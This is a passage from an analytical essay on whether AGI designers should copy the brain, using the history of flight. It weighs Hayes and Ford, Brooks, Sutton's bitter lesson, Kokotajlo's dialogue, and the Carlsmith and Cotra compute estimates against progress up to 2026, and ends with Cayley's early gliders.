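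Hayes and Ford then compare psychology to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamics. The general ideas of computer science apply to both computers and nervous systems, just as aerodynamics covers both metal and feathered wings. On this view, a machine can succeed without matching people at everything. Aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, but Hayes and Ford doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

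### Does the argument count against copying the brain?

Hayes and Ford objected to imitating human behaviour, which is a different project from copying how the brain works. Byrnes doesn't care whether an AGI could pass for a person. He wants to copy the brain's learning algorithm, which he could reasonably call a governing principle, so most of their argument doesn't apply to his approach.

The airfoil step does bear on his project. If it is right, people who study the brain without a theory of intelligence won't recognise the important part, so they would do better to build machines first and look at the brain afterwards. But researchers sometimes find a useful component before they have a theory of it. Neuroscientists found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges around 1960, more than thirty years before sparse coding explained why such cells encode natural images efficiently.

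The recent history of AI also poses a problem for Hayes and Ford. They wrote that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, and that human conversation might always be beyond computers. Developers of large language models begin by training them to predict human text, which is about as direct an imitation of human behaviour as anyone has tried. These models became the most general AI systems yet built. Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people dispute whether they have passed the Turing test. French (2000) argued that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy of ourselves" could pass. If any language model has passed, he was wrong, because a language model is clearly not such a copy.

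Hayes and Ford could answer that developers use imitation as a training method, not as a goal. A company that wants software written doesn't care whether the model seems human, and it goes on to train the model on whether its code works. That is fair, but imitation has still proved far more productive than they expected. Language models copy what people produce without copying how the brain produces it, so their success supports imitating people and, if anything, counts against imitating neurons.

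The argument also does not rule out the Turing test as a criterion, because a test can be a poor goal and still be informative when a machine passes it. *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) points out that Turing wanted to replace the vague metaphysical question of whether machines can think with one that people could test.

### Other versions of the argument

Yazdani and Whitby (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already used flight to answer John Searle, a philosopher who denied that a machine could understand anything merely by running the right program. The paper's subtitle, "building birds out of beer cans", alludes to the idea that a computer made of old beer cans could have a mind, which Searle liked to mock. Yazdani and Whitby propose to define AI much as one would define aerodynamics, as a search for general laws of intelligence in people and machines alike.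 The analogy works well against anyone who thinks that machines are made of the wrong material, since aluminium aircraft fly. It is weaker against Searle's suspicion that a computer only simulates thought, because a simulated flight doesn't transport anyone. This hardly matters for AGI, which people define by the work it can do, because a simulated proof of a theorem is still a proof.

Whitby later argued on his own that the Turing test had led AI into a blind alley. He allows that it inspired the field until about 1966, but thinks it mostly distracted researchers after that. He particularly objects that the test gives no hint of how to pass it, so people assume that the best way to build an intelligent machine is to imitate a human being. He compares this to carving statues when people need tools. He would prefer a definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on our intuitions about ourselves,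 and suggests that it include the ability to form clear goals.

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) makes a related point with a parable about an island where seagulls are the only flying things anyone has seen. Unable to define flight, the islanders agree that a machine can fly if nobody can distinguish its flight from a seagull's. Anything that passes this test can fly, but a helicopter would fail it even though it flies. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same point in the standard AI textbook, joking that aeronautical engineers don't define their aim as building machines that could fool a pigeon. They propose replacing the goal of imitation with that of building rational agents, and define a rational agent as one that acts to bring about the best outcome it can expect. This definition doesn't mention people or brains.

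In Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark contrasts the Wright brothers with Clément Ader, a French inventor of steam-powered flying machines. He says Ader was obsessed with mimicking nature, while the Wrights built wind tunnels and tested what worked. Yann LeCun, speaking on the same panel, took the milder view that one can get inspiration from biology without just copying it, which few advocates of brain-like AGI would dispute.

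Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, updates the argument by pointing out that human thought was shaped by slow neurons and limited energy and memory, and that computers have none of these limitations in the same form. Banerjee cites three AI systems that perform very well without reasoning as people do: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the GPT language models. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are specialists, so they are weak evidence about general intelligence. The GPT models are better evidence, though they learned their abilities from human writing.

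Banerjee also doubts that flight is a good guide in every respect. People want AI to be safe, fair and comprehensible as well as effective, and a machine that thinks like a person may be easier to understand and trust. Banerjee therefore recommends hybrids that use human-like reasoning where it helps people follow what the system is doing. But this conflates thinking like a person with being built like a brain. A system that explained its reasons in familiar terms would be easier to supervise, but one that merely copied the brain's circuits might not be, since neuroscientists find those circuits very hard to interpret.

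### Copying the seats

In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a well-known story about copying the wrong thing. Researchers trying to achieve artificial flight in the 1890s travel by time machine to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return home thrilled that flight is possible on a grand scale and try to duplicate what they saw. They make great progress on reclining seats and double-glazed windows. Some suggest hollow tubing for the seat frames to save weight, but the others reason that weight is obviously not a problem, since such an enormous aeroplane could fly.

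The passengers mistakenly copied features that were easy to see but had nothing to do with staying in the air. Brooks thought AI researchers had done the same by starting with the parts of human thought that people notice in themselves, such as reasoning with symbols. He still accepted biology as a guide. Jordanous (2020), looking back on the paper, describes his belief that AI should follow the evolutionary development of human intelligence. Brooks's robots had no central model of the world and ran on independent layers of simple reactions. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) said this approach had more in common with biological systems than with what people usually called AI. His route, from simple animals upwards, resembles the one that Zador and colleagues later proposed, and the success of language models counts against it in the same way.

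In Brooks's story, a few of the time travellers glimpse an engine with its cover off and become preoccupied with it. Brooks calls them connectionists, the name at the time for people who worked on neural networks. He was teasing them, but the engine was well worth noticing. Neural networks later overtook the other approaches to AI, even though their designers had taken only a rough idea from the brain.

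Admirers of the brain can therefore use the history of flight to support their view. One essayist compares aeroplanes with airships, which were already flying when the Wrights began. Airships float, which owes nothing to birds, but aeroplanes are held up by wings, which deserve the name even though they have no feathers and don't flap. On this reading, AI programs with hand-written rules were like airships and neural networks are like aeroplanes. A network's web of adjustable connections corresponds to the wing, and the many biological details it leaves out correspond to feathers.

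This version of the history is closer to Hayes and Ford's than it looks. Both sides agree that inventors were right to drop the feathers and keep the airfoil, and that a full theory of flight came later. They disagree about whether birds deserve credit for the wing. The more important question for AGI designers is whether the brain has features that engineers haven't yet copied and that matter as much to intelligence as the wing does to flight. Designers can't learn this from the history of flight. They would need a theory of intelligence to tell which of the brain's features are essential and which are incidental.

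### Is there an aerodynamics of intelligence?

The main objection to this argument is that nobody has such a theory. An aircraft designer can calculate lift from the formula *L* = ½*ρv*²*SC*, where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle and can be measured in a wind tunnel. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift for both a gull and a jet. There is no comparable formula for calculating a learning system's intelligence from a description of the system and its experience. Advice to follow the principles is of little use to an engineer who doesn't know what they are, and Hayes and Ford themselves say that copying is sensible when ignorance is almost total.

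Researchers now have several candidates for general laws of intelligence. Going by the example of the lift formula, a good candidate should hold for both brains and machines and be useful to designers.

**Computation theory.** Hayes and Ford proposed that computer science play the role in AI that aerodynamics plays in flight, and some of its laws do cover both people and machines. A clerk or a supercomputer sorting ten cards by comparing two at a time needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because the cards can start in 3,628,800 different orders, each comparison can at best halve the number of possibilities, and 21 halvings aren't enough. But such results apply to exactly stated problems, and nobody knows how to state general intelligence that way.

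The most general claim in the field is the Church–Turing thesis. As *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* states it, a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute any function that one can compute by following well-defined steps. The thesis is unprovable, but it has held up for ninety years. If what the brain does is computable, a computer with enough time and memory could do it too. That supports using the brain as an existence proof, but it doesn't help a designer find the program.

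Statistical learning theory studies how well a learner that has done well on its training examples will do on new ones. Suppose a learner picks one rule from a set of *H* possible rules after seeing *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its error rate on new examples from the same source will exceed its error rate on the old ones by no more than √((ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*)). With a thousand rules and ten thousand examples, one can be 99 percent sure that the gap is at most 2.4 percentage points. The result doesn't depend on what the learner is made of, and a designer can use it to work out how many examples to collect.

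The same formula gives no useful limit for large neural networks. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. With a million examples, the formula allows a gap of about 74, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues say in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that neural networks still learn and generalise better than the classical theories can guarantee or explain. A designer who trusted this formula in 2010 would have avoided the large neural networks that later succeeded.

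Part of the trouble is that the theory makes no assumptions about the world. Simon and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no single strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Any learner that works must exploit some regularity in its data. Photographs and sound recordings share certain statistical patterns, for example, and word frequencies follow a similar curve in many languages. A theory of learning may therefore need an account of what natural data are like before it can predict much.

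**Bayesian inference.** Bayes' theorem gives the correct way to revise beliefs given new evidence. The probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* is proportional to *P*(*d*|*h*), how well the hypothesis predicts the data, times *P*(*h*), how plausible it was beforehand. Russell and Norvig's rational agent combines these probabilities with a measure of how good each outcome would be, then takes the action with the best average result. Some neuroscientists think the brain approximates this calculation, so it is a serious candidate for a shared law.

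The exact calculation is feasible only for small or specially structured problems. A hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, and a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them every second would need some forty thousand years. Russell and Norvig accept that perfect rationality is out of reach in complex environments. LeCun goes further in *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, complaining about "religious probabilists" and saying that nobody knows how to make a model of the world completely probabilistic. Any real system has to approximate, and although the theorem describes what a good answer is, it doesn't specify which approximation to use or how plausible each hypothesis should be at the start.

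**Scaling laws.** Researchers found scaling laws by experiment. When they train networks of one general design at many sizes, the loss *L* (the error on new data) falls smoothly as the computation *C* increases, roughly as *L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^*α*, where *C*₀ and *α* are constants fitted to the results. Similar curves hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data. In 2020 researchers measured an *α* of about 0.05 for language models, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Developers use such curves to decide how large a network to train and on how much data, which makes scaling laws the most useful of the candidates so far.

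Scaling laws are still some way from a science of intelligence. Simon and colleagues report that nobody knows why the curves have this form or can reliably predict *α* in realistic cases without measuring it. A curve fitted to one design can't show whether a different design would do better. The curves also predict loss, which is only loosely related to whether a system can run a company or prove a theorem. They describe artificial networks, and researchers can't test whether human brains obey the same law because they can't train the same brain at different sizes.

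Simon and colleagues think that a proper theory is on its way, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network's weights. In the usual arrangement, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so a value that suits a small network is too high for a large one. Theorists studied the mathematics of infinitely wide networks and worked out how to adjust the settings according to width so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Developers can now tune a small network and reuse the result on a large one, which would cost much more to tune directly.

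This is much like what aeronautical engineers do when they test a small model in a wind tunnel. Simon and colleagues compare it to the Reynolds number, which combines a pipe's width with the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it, and predicts whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent. Engineers can use that number without working out the fluid's path. The theory of learning rates doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at realistic network widths. It also covers only how to train a network that developers have already chosen, which matters less than the kind of network they choose.

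None of these candidates is to intelligence what aerodynamics is to flight. Computation theory and Bayesian inference apply to both brains and machines but leave nearly every design decision open. Scaling laws and learning-rate theory help with design decisions but have no established connection to brains. There are signs that a law that both applies to brains and guides design might exist. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that networks with different designs, and even networks trained on images and on text, represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow more capable. Some of these similarities, such as edge detectors, extend to animals. If many different learners are converging on the same solutions, some general principle probably explains why. But the amount of convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, and the match with brains remains controversial.

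### Which comes first, the theory or the machine?

The lack of a theory would defeat Hayes and Ford's case if engineers needed one before they could build anything. Simon and colleagues give a different account of flight, in which inventors developed aeroplanes by trial and error, with some inspiration from nature. This work helped to motivate aerodynamic theory, which later improved aircraft and explained how birds fly. Simon and colleagues add that steam engines came before thermodynamics. They also admit that theory plays little part in the everyday practice of deep learning, so AI seems to be following the same course.

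They also answer colleagues who think decades of failure show that a theory is impossible. They say that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, and that the systems most worth explaining are recent. An AI researcher can record every weight at every step of training, which no biologist can do with an animal's synapses. They expect theorists to settle many of the main open problems within about ten years.

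If they are right about the order of events, the first AGI may exist before anyone can explain it. The case for principles would then be less useful as a guide to building it, though still persuasive as an account of how people will eventually understand intelligence. Engineers need ideas in the meantime, and the flight analogy gives them no reason to ignore the brain as one source among several.

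Without a theory, nobody can calculate how far current methods will go either. Brooks makes this point with another aviation analogy in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares early AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects deep learning to affect the world as much as aviation did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Improving winged aircraft cannot get anyone there, because rockets work on different principles, and he thinks even a century of improvements to the basic designs of current AI would likewise fall short of human-level intelligence.

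Brooks adds that we don't know how strong the gravity is. On a planet with the Earth's density and twice its diameter, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly about whether such rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. Brooks believes we are just as ignorant about human-level AI.

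This undermines his own forecast. If nobody knows what human-level intelligence requires, we can't be sure that current methods lack it. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them, so the comparison illustrates his view without supporting it. One of his readers objected that there is only empty space on the way to the Moon, whereas AI researchers can expect to build many useful fragments of a mind on the way to a whole one. Later progress has fit the reader's description better. Networks descended from the ones Brooks had in mind now do long software tasks, and one of them, Claude, helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported and the Lean community blog confirmed. These networks may still fall short of AGI, but nobody has found a principle that would prevent them from reaching it.

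## The case for scaling simple methods

The engineers who built those networks had no theory of intelligence and took little from the brain's anatomy. Some researchers conclude that building AGI requires neither. They think developers should choose general methods that improve with more computation and then supply it, since computation gets cheaper every year. On this view, the brain is useful mainly for guessing how much computation AGI will need.

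### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Researchers miss this because the computation available to them changes little during a typical project. For a few years, building in expert knowledge is the best way to improve a program, but then computation becomes so much cheaper that a simpler method does better.

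His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 searched through a huge number of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode what strong players understand about the game, and Sutton recalls that they took the defeat badly and complained that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with programs that, as well as searching, learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or cylinders, but later abandoned them for networks that learn their own features.

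Sutton names two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation: search, which tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning, which adjusts a system to fit its experience. He wants programmers to build in these methods and leave out their own conclusions about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is too complicated for anyone to write down.

Within a week, Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that people had contributed more to these successes than Sutton acknowledged. The networks that succeeded at vision used convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point in an image. People designed them this way so that a network wouldn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of a photograph. Brooks was right about those networks, but later ones, based on transformers, did without most of this built-in help once developers trained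 them on enough images, as Sutton would have predicted.

Sutton's essay warns specifically against building in "how we think we think", though it is often taken as an argument against imitating the brain in general. The two differ because people's impressions of their own thinking are a poor guide to what their neurons do. His warning counts against the plan of Zador and colleagues to give machines an animal's innate skills, but it hardly applies to Byrnes, who wants to copy a learning algorithm and let it learn the rest.

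### Sutton on language models

Enthusiasts for large language models often cite the essay in their support, but Sutton thinks they are mistaken. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Patel, he says that a language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what would happen. A system that learns from experience acts, predicts the result and changes when the prediction fails. A language model in use doesn't change, however surprising the reply it gets. Sutton also denies that it has a goal, since predicting the next token has no effect on the world, and he doesn't see how an answer can be right or wrong for a system without a goal.

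Sutton therefore expects language models to become another case of the bitter lesson. They use huge amounts of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge, and the supply of human text is finite. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He admires them as a breakthrough in language, which he estimates is about a quarter of intelligence.

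Patel suggested that imitation could be a starting point. A model that has learned from human text already gets some answers right, so a developer can reward those answers and let it improve from there. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then switched to methods that scale, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they got locked into the first approach.

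The evidence since then favours Patel on this point. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, that were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's o3 was worse at predicting text than the company's GPT-4.5 but had more reinforcement learning, and it scored 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Reinforcement learning adds something that imitation doesn't, as Sutton would expect. But developers added it to language models, and the combination has worked well.

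Sutton makes an exception for mathematics. The rules of proof are known in advance, so a program can plan without learning how the world behaves. The exception would include proving the Riemann hypothesis. It applies less well to software, since an AI agent that runs its own code often has to find out what an unfamiliar system does.

Sutton's complaint that language models stop learning once they are in use is harder to answer. He proposes a two-part remedy for the damage that new learning does to old knowledge. Each weight gets its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so most weights hardly change when the system learns something new. The training program also keeps adding units with random weights, because an ordinary network loses its initial randomness as it learns. In July 2026 he left the AI company Keen to pursue these ideas at a new one, Oak Lab, which aims to build an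 AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

The brain uses roughly twenty watts. Sutton, who wrote the standard text on scaling, told the Chinese outlet Yicai that this low power use proves computers could be far more efficient, and that his company wants a more brain-like way of computing, with data kept where it is processed (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. So Sutton uses the brain as a yardstick for energy and a source of ideas about hardware and learning, but refuses to treat it as a constraint.

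### Kokotajlo on what evolution would do anyway

Someone might accept everything in Sutton's essay and still think the brain is too intricate for any big, simple network to match. Kokotajlo addresses this worry with a dialogue between Shorty, who expects AGI soon, and Longs, who expects it much later. They also argue about flying machines in the late nineteenth century.

Shorty argues that brains are giant neural networks, so people can probably build AGI by making giant neural networks. Longs replies that the two differ. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, while brains seem to do something closer to Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. A diagram of neurons and connection strengths may leave out chemistry that matters. Brains also grow new neurons and find new uses for tissue after an injury. The nineteenth-century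 Longs raises similar objections to flying machines, saying that birds flap while machines have propellers, that engineers' drawings ignore the air seeping between feathers, and that no machine can regrow its feathers.

Shorty answers that the key variables are size and training time. When Kokotajlo wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of a brain, but networks were growing fast. Shorty thinks that once developers could train one as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, they should need only a few years to work out the remaining details. Longs replies that nobody knows what the key variables are. Brains learn from less data than artificial networks and nobody can explain why, just as nobody in the 1890s could explain how birds soared for miles without flapping. Evolution also needed billions of generations to produce brains and soaring birds.

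Kokotajlo mostly defends Shorty, and his data on historical engines suggest that the nineteenth-century Shorty was right. He argues that more size makes it easier to find a design that works. A sufficiently powerful engine can lift many crude designs, so an inventor is far more likely to find one that works. He doesn't claim that enlarging a failed design will make it work, and a stronger engine would not have got Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine into the air.

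Suppose, then, that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be generally intelligent. Kokotajlo gives five reasons why evolution would have produced the brains we have anyway:

1. Evolved things tend to be hard to understand even where a simple design would do. People watched buzzards glide from horizon to horizon long before they realised that air moves up and down.
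2. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder still. Clever modules and instincts are cheaper.
3. An animal can't easily get ten times the experience, because a childhood ten times longer gives it many more chances to be eaten. Inborn behaviour saves it the time.
4. Evolution tests millions of individuals over millions of generations in any case, so refinements to the brain's structure come at no extra cost.
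5. An animal whose brain started as a blank slate might be very capable and have no interest in reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to give animals the right motives and add nothing to their intelligence.

The last reason fits well with Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts.

If these reasons are right, it proves little that the brain has some property X that AI lacks and that evolution took a very long time to produce. Kokotajlo says the objection must also show that AGI needs X and that researchers are unlikely to find X soon after they have large enough networks and enough training time. He expects them to find many such properties quickly, by automated search, by making their networks bigger still, or by ordinary ingenuity, with some help from biology. Aeroplanes, for example, never needed a bird's energy efficiency, and inventors worked out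 the stability and control they did need. Kokotajlo thinks a decent argument on both points can be made for some properties, and he sketches one for data efficiency, though it didn't persuade him.

This is a good way to filter out weak objections, but as a positive case for Shorty it depends on flight alone, and Kokotajlo accepts that one precedent is weak evidence. One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. We know fusion is possible because it powers stars, and physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what temperature, density and confinement a reactor needs, but the remaining details have taken many decades. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved only once and may therefore be harder. The fusion example is stronger, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence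 would find itself alone however easy the step had been.

### Brain computation and biological anchors

Shorty's forecast depends on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough attempt in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He used four methods. The first, which is the usual one, multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate and the operations per spike, and gave him 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The second takes a part of the nervous system whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing required to the whole brain. The third uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and the fourth considers how much information neurons can send one another. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more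 likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent.

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that somebody already has the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. People often leave out this condition when they repeat his number. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could perhaps run a mind, but somebody would still need to train or write the software.

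In a draft report of the same year, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, his colleague Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared several answers based on biology and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

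| Anchor | Assumption | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as one brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | The system does about as much computing per second as a brain, and needs as many examples as trends in machine learning predict for its size | 65% |
| Genome | The system has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
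| Evolution | Training must repeat all the computation that nervous systems have performed since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The three neural-network versions differ in how long the system must act before its trainers can tell whether it did well. This takes about a second for predicting a word but could take years for running a business, and the compute needed for training grows in proportion to this time. The evolution anchor requires the most compute. Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment in the past performed a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Nervous systems have existed for more than 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total over evolution is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

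She then forecast how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would raise their spending. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

### Working the lifetime anchor

Shorty relies on the anchor to which Cotra gave the least weight. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in all. A network ten times the size would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and training it for ten times as long would take 10²⁶ FLOP. Given Carlsmith's range for the synapse method, both totals could easily be a hundred times too high or too low.

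GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or a third of a lifetime. Google's PaLM passed the lifetime mark in 2022 with about 2.5 × 10²⁴. AI companies now mostly keep such figures secret, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, noted that the company's largest models could still have used more, and assumed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them.

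Leading developers therefore use roughly as much compute as it would take to train a network ten times the size of a brain for ten lifetimes, but they have not trained such a network. A training run takes roughly 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens, so the same total can go to a large network trained on little data or a small network trained on a lot. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, and 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) gives the 2.5 × 10²⁴ above. A network with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse at the low end of the usual range, would use up 10²⁴ FLOP after only about 1.7 billion tokens, or one or two for every second of a thirty-year life. PaLM was nearly two hundred times smaller than that and was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

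Even the number of parameters is now ambiguous, because many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. If they have eight times as many in total, as he assumes, the total is 3.6 trillion. The smaller number determines how much computing the model does, and the larger one determines how much it can store. Synapses both compute and store, so neither number is the obvious one to compare with a brain's synapse count, but that count is more than twenty-five times even the larger number.

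How much this matters depends on why scaling works. If total computation is the key variable, developers have already run Shorty's experiment, with impressive results, but if size itself matters, nobody has run it yet.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks all such calculations are worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that a brain and an AGI would use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses doesn't help us estimate how much an AGI would need. He points to earlier failures, such as Hans Moravec's 1988 estimate that 10¹³ operations a second would match a brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They reached it several years earlier, but no AGI appeared.

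The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second, while he could consider only a few. Nobody could have worked out how much computation the program needed by measuring his neurons. The amount needed to beat him wasn't fixed either, since programs on ordinary phones now play better than the 1997 machine with far less hardware.

Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from ideas that nobody had in 2020, which would make it pointless to calculate what the algorithms of 2020 needed. He still suspected that AGI would arrive before Cotra's median.

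Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used Cotra's report to set bounds, not to pick a date. He argued that if crude methods would work with an amount of computation that people could soon afford, better ideas could only make AGI arrive sooner, so nobody should be confident that it was far off. That is a reasonable defence of using the anchors as upper limits, but not of the lifetime anchor, which is supposed to indicate roughly when AGI becomes feasible.

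Kokotajlo's version depends less on biology. He asks how much "special sauce" AGI needs beyond size and training time, and describes this as very similar to Cotra's question about the algorithms of 2020. Forecasters have to guess at the answer, and the brain is one place to start. Neural networks also suit comparison with the brain better than chess programs did, because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying signals by connection strengths, which is at least roughly what synapses do.

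### The forecasts in late 2026

Carlsmith's estimate has held up well. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. If Nesov's guess of 450 billion parameters is right, a model writing a hundred tokens a second needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure for a brain. A model several times larger would still need less than that figure. Today's systems can complete software tasks that take an expert about a week. This suggests that much intellectual work needs less computation than a brain performs, though it doesn't show how much the rest would need.

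Cotra's median now looks too late, largely because she underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, making it four to eight times smaller after six years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the requirement fell threefold every year between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the recent fall has been 16-fold to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with results that others had already achieved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold fall each year. After six years of progress, 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 at the threefold rate, or about 5 × 10³⁰ at the sixfold rate. These rates come from different tests and may not compound so neatly, but they put current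 training runs thousands of times or more beyond the lifetime anchor.

Yudkowsky was right that new ideas would make the calculations less accurate. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. But new ideas have had a smaller effect than Yudkowsky expected, since developers still use transformers and backpropagation, as they did in 2020.

The lifetime anchor is the hardest to judge. Language models became widely useful at about the time their training passed 10²⁴ FLOP, which seems to support Shorty. But Cotra's anchors span seventeen orders of magnitude, so one of them was likely to be close to any outcome. There is also no agreed date of AGI to check the forecast against. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said in July 2026 that AGI might still be five, ten or even twenty years away.

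Kaplan's figures also show that scaling has involved more than waiting for cheaper chips and training bigger copies of the same network. This is consistent with Sutton's view, since he told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided that they improve with more computation. Researchers still have to find those algorithms, and the bitter lesson doesn't rule out looking for them in the brain.

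## What the invention of the aeroplane shows

Kokotajlo appeals to the aeroplane, as Hayes and Ford did, but draws a different lesson from it. Hayes and Ford argue that inventors succeeded once they stopped copying birds and worked out the principles of flight. According to Kokotajlo, they succeeded once engines became light enough, and their other ideas mainly affected who succeeded first. The inventors' papers, letters and court testimony partly support both accounts.

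### Cayley and Lilienthal

In 1804 Sir George Cayley, an English country squire, flew a model glider no more than a metre long. It already had the basic form of an aeroplane, with a fixed wing, a body, and a tail that had horizontal and vertical surfaces. NASA's documentary history *The Achievement of Flight* reports that earlier inventors had thought of a flying machine as a single organic system, like a bird, that did everything at once. Cayley gave each job to a separate part. The wing would provide lift, the tail stability and control, and an engine would drive the machine forward.

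The fixed wing was a break with birds, but Cayley arrived at it partly by watching them. His three-part paper of 1809 and 1810 began with a large bird skimming on outstretched wings. The air pushes at right angles to the wing, and Cayley divided that push into an upward part, which supports the bird, and a backward part, which slows it down. The bird isn't flapping, so a fixed wing can evidently hold up a weight as long as something overcomes the backward part. He also measured a rook, which had about a square foot of wing for each pound of weight and could skim at 34.5 feet per second, and used those figures to estimate how much a machine's wings would carry.

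Birds also helped Cayley to reject a bad theory. Newton's mechanics implied that the push of the air on a tilted surface varies with the square of the sine of the angle. At six degrees, the push would be about one hundredth of that on the same surface held square to the wind, but French experimenters had measured four tenths. Cayley called the theory "of no use in this case" and pointed out that birds get plenty of support from wings held almost level. An inventor who believed the theory despite the evidence from birds would have given up on fixed wings.

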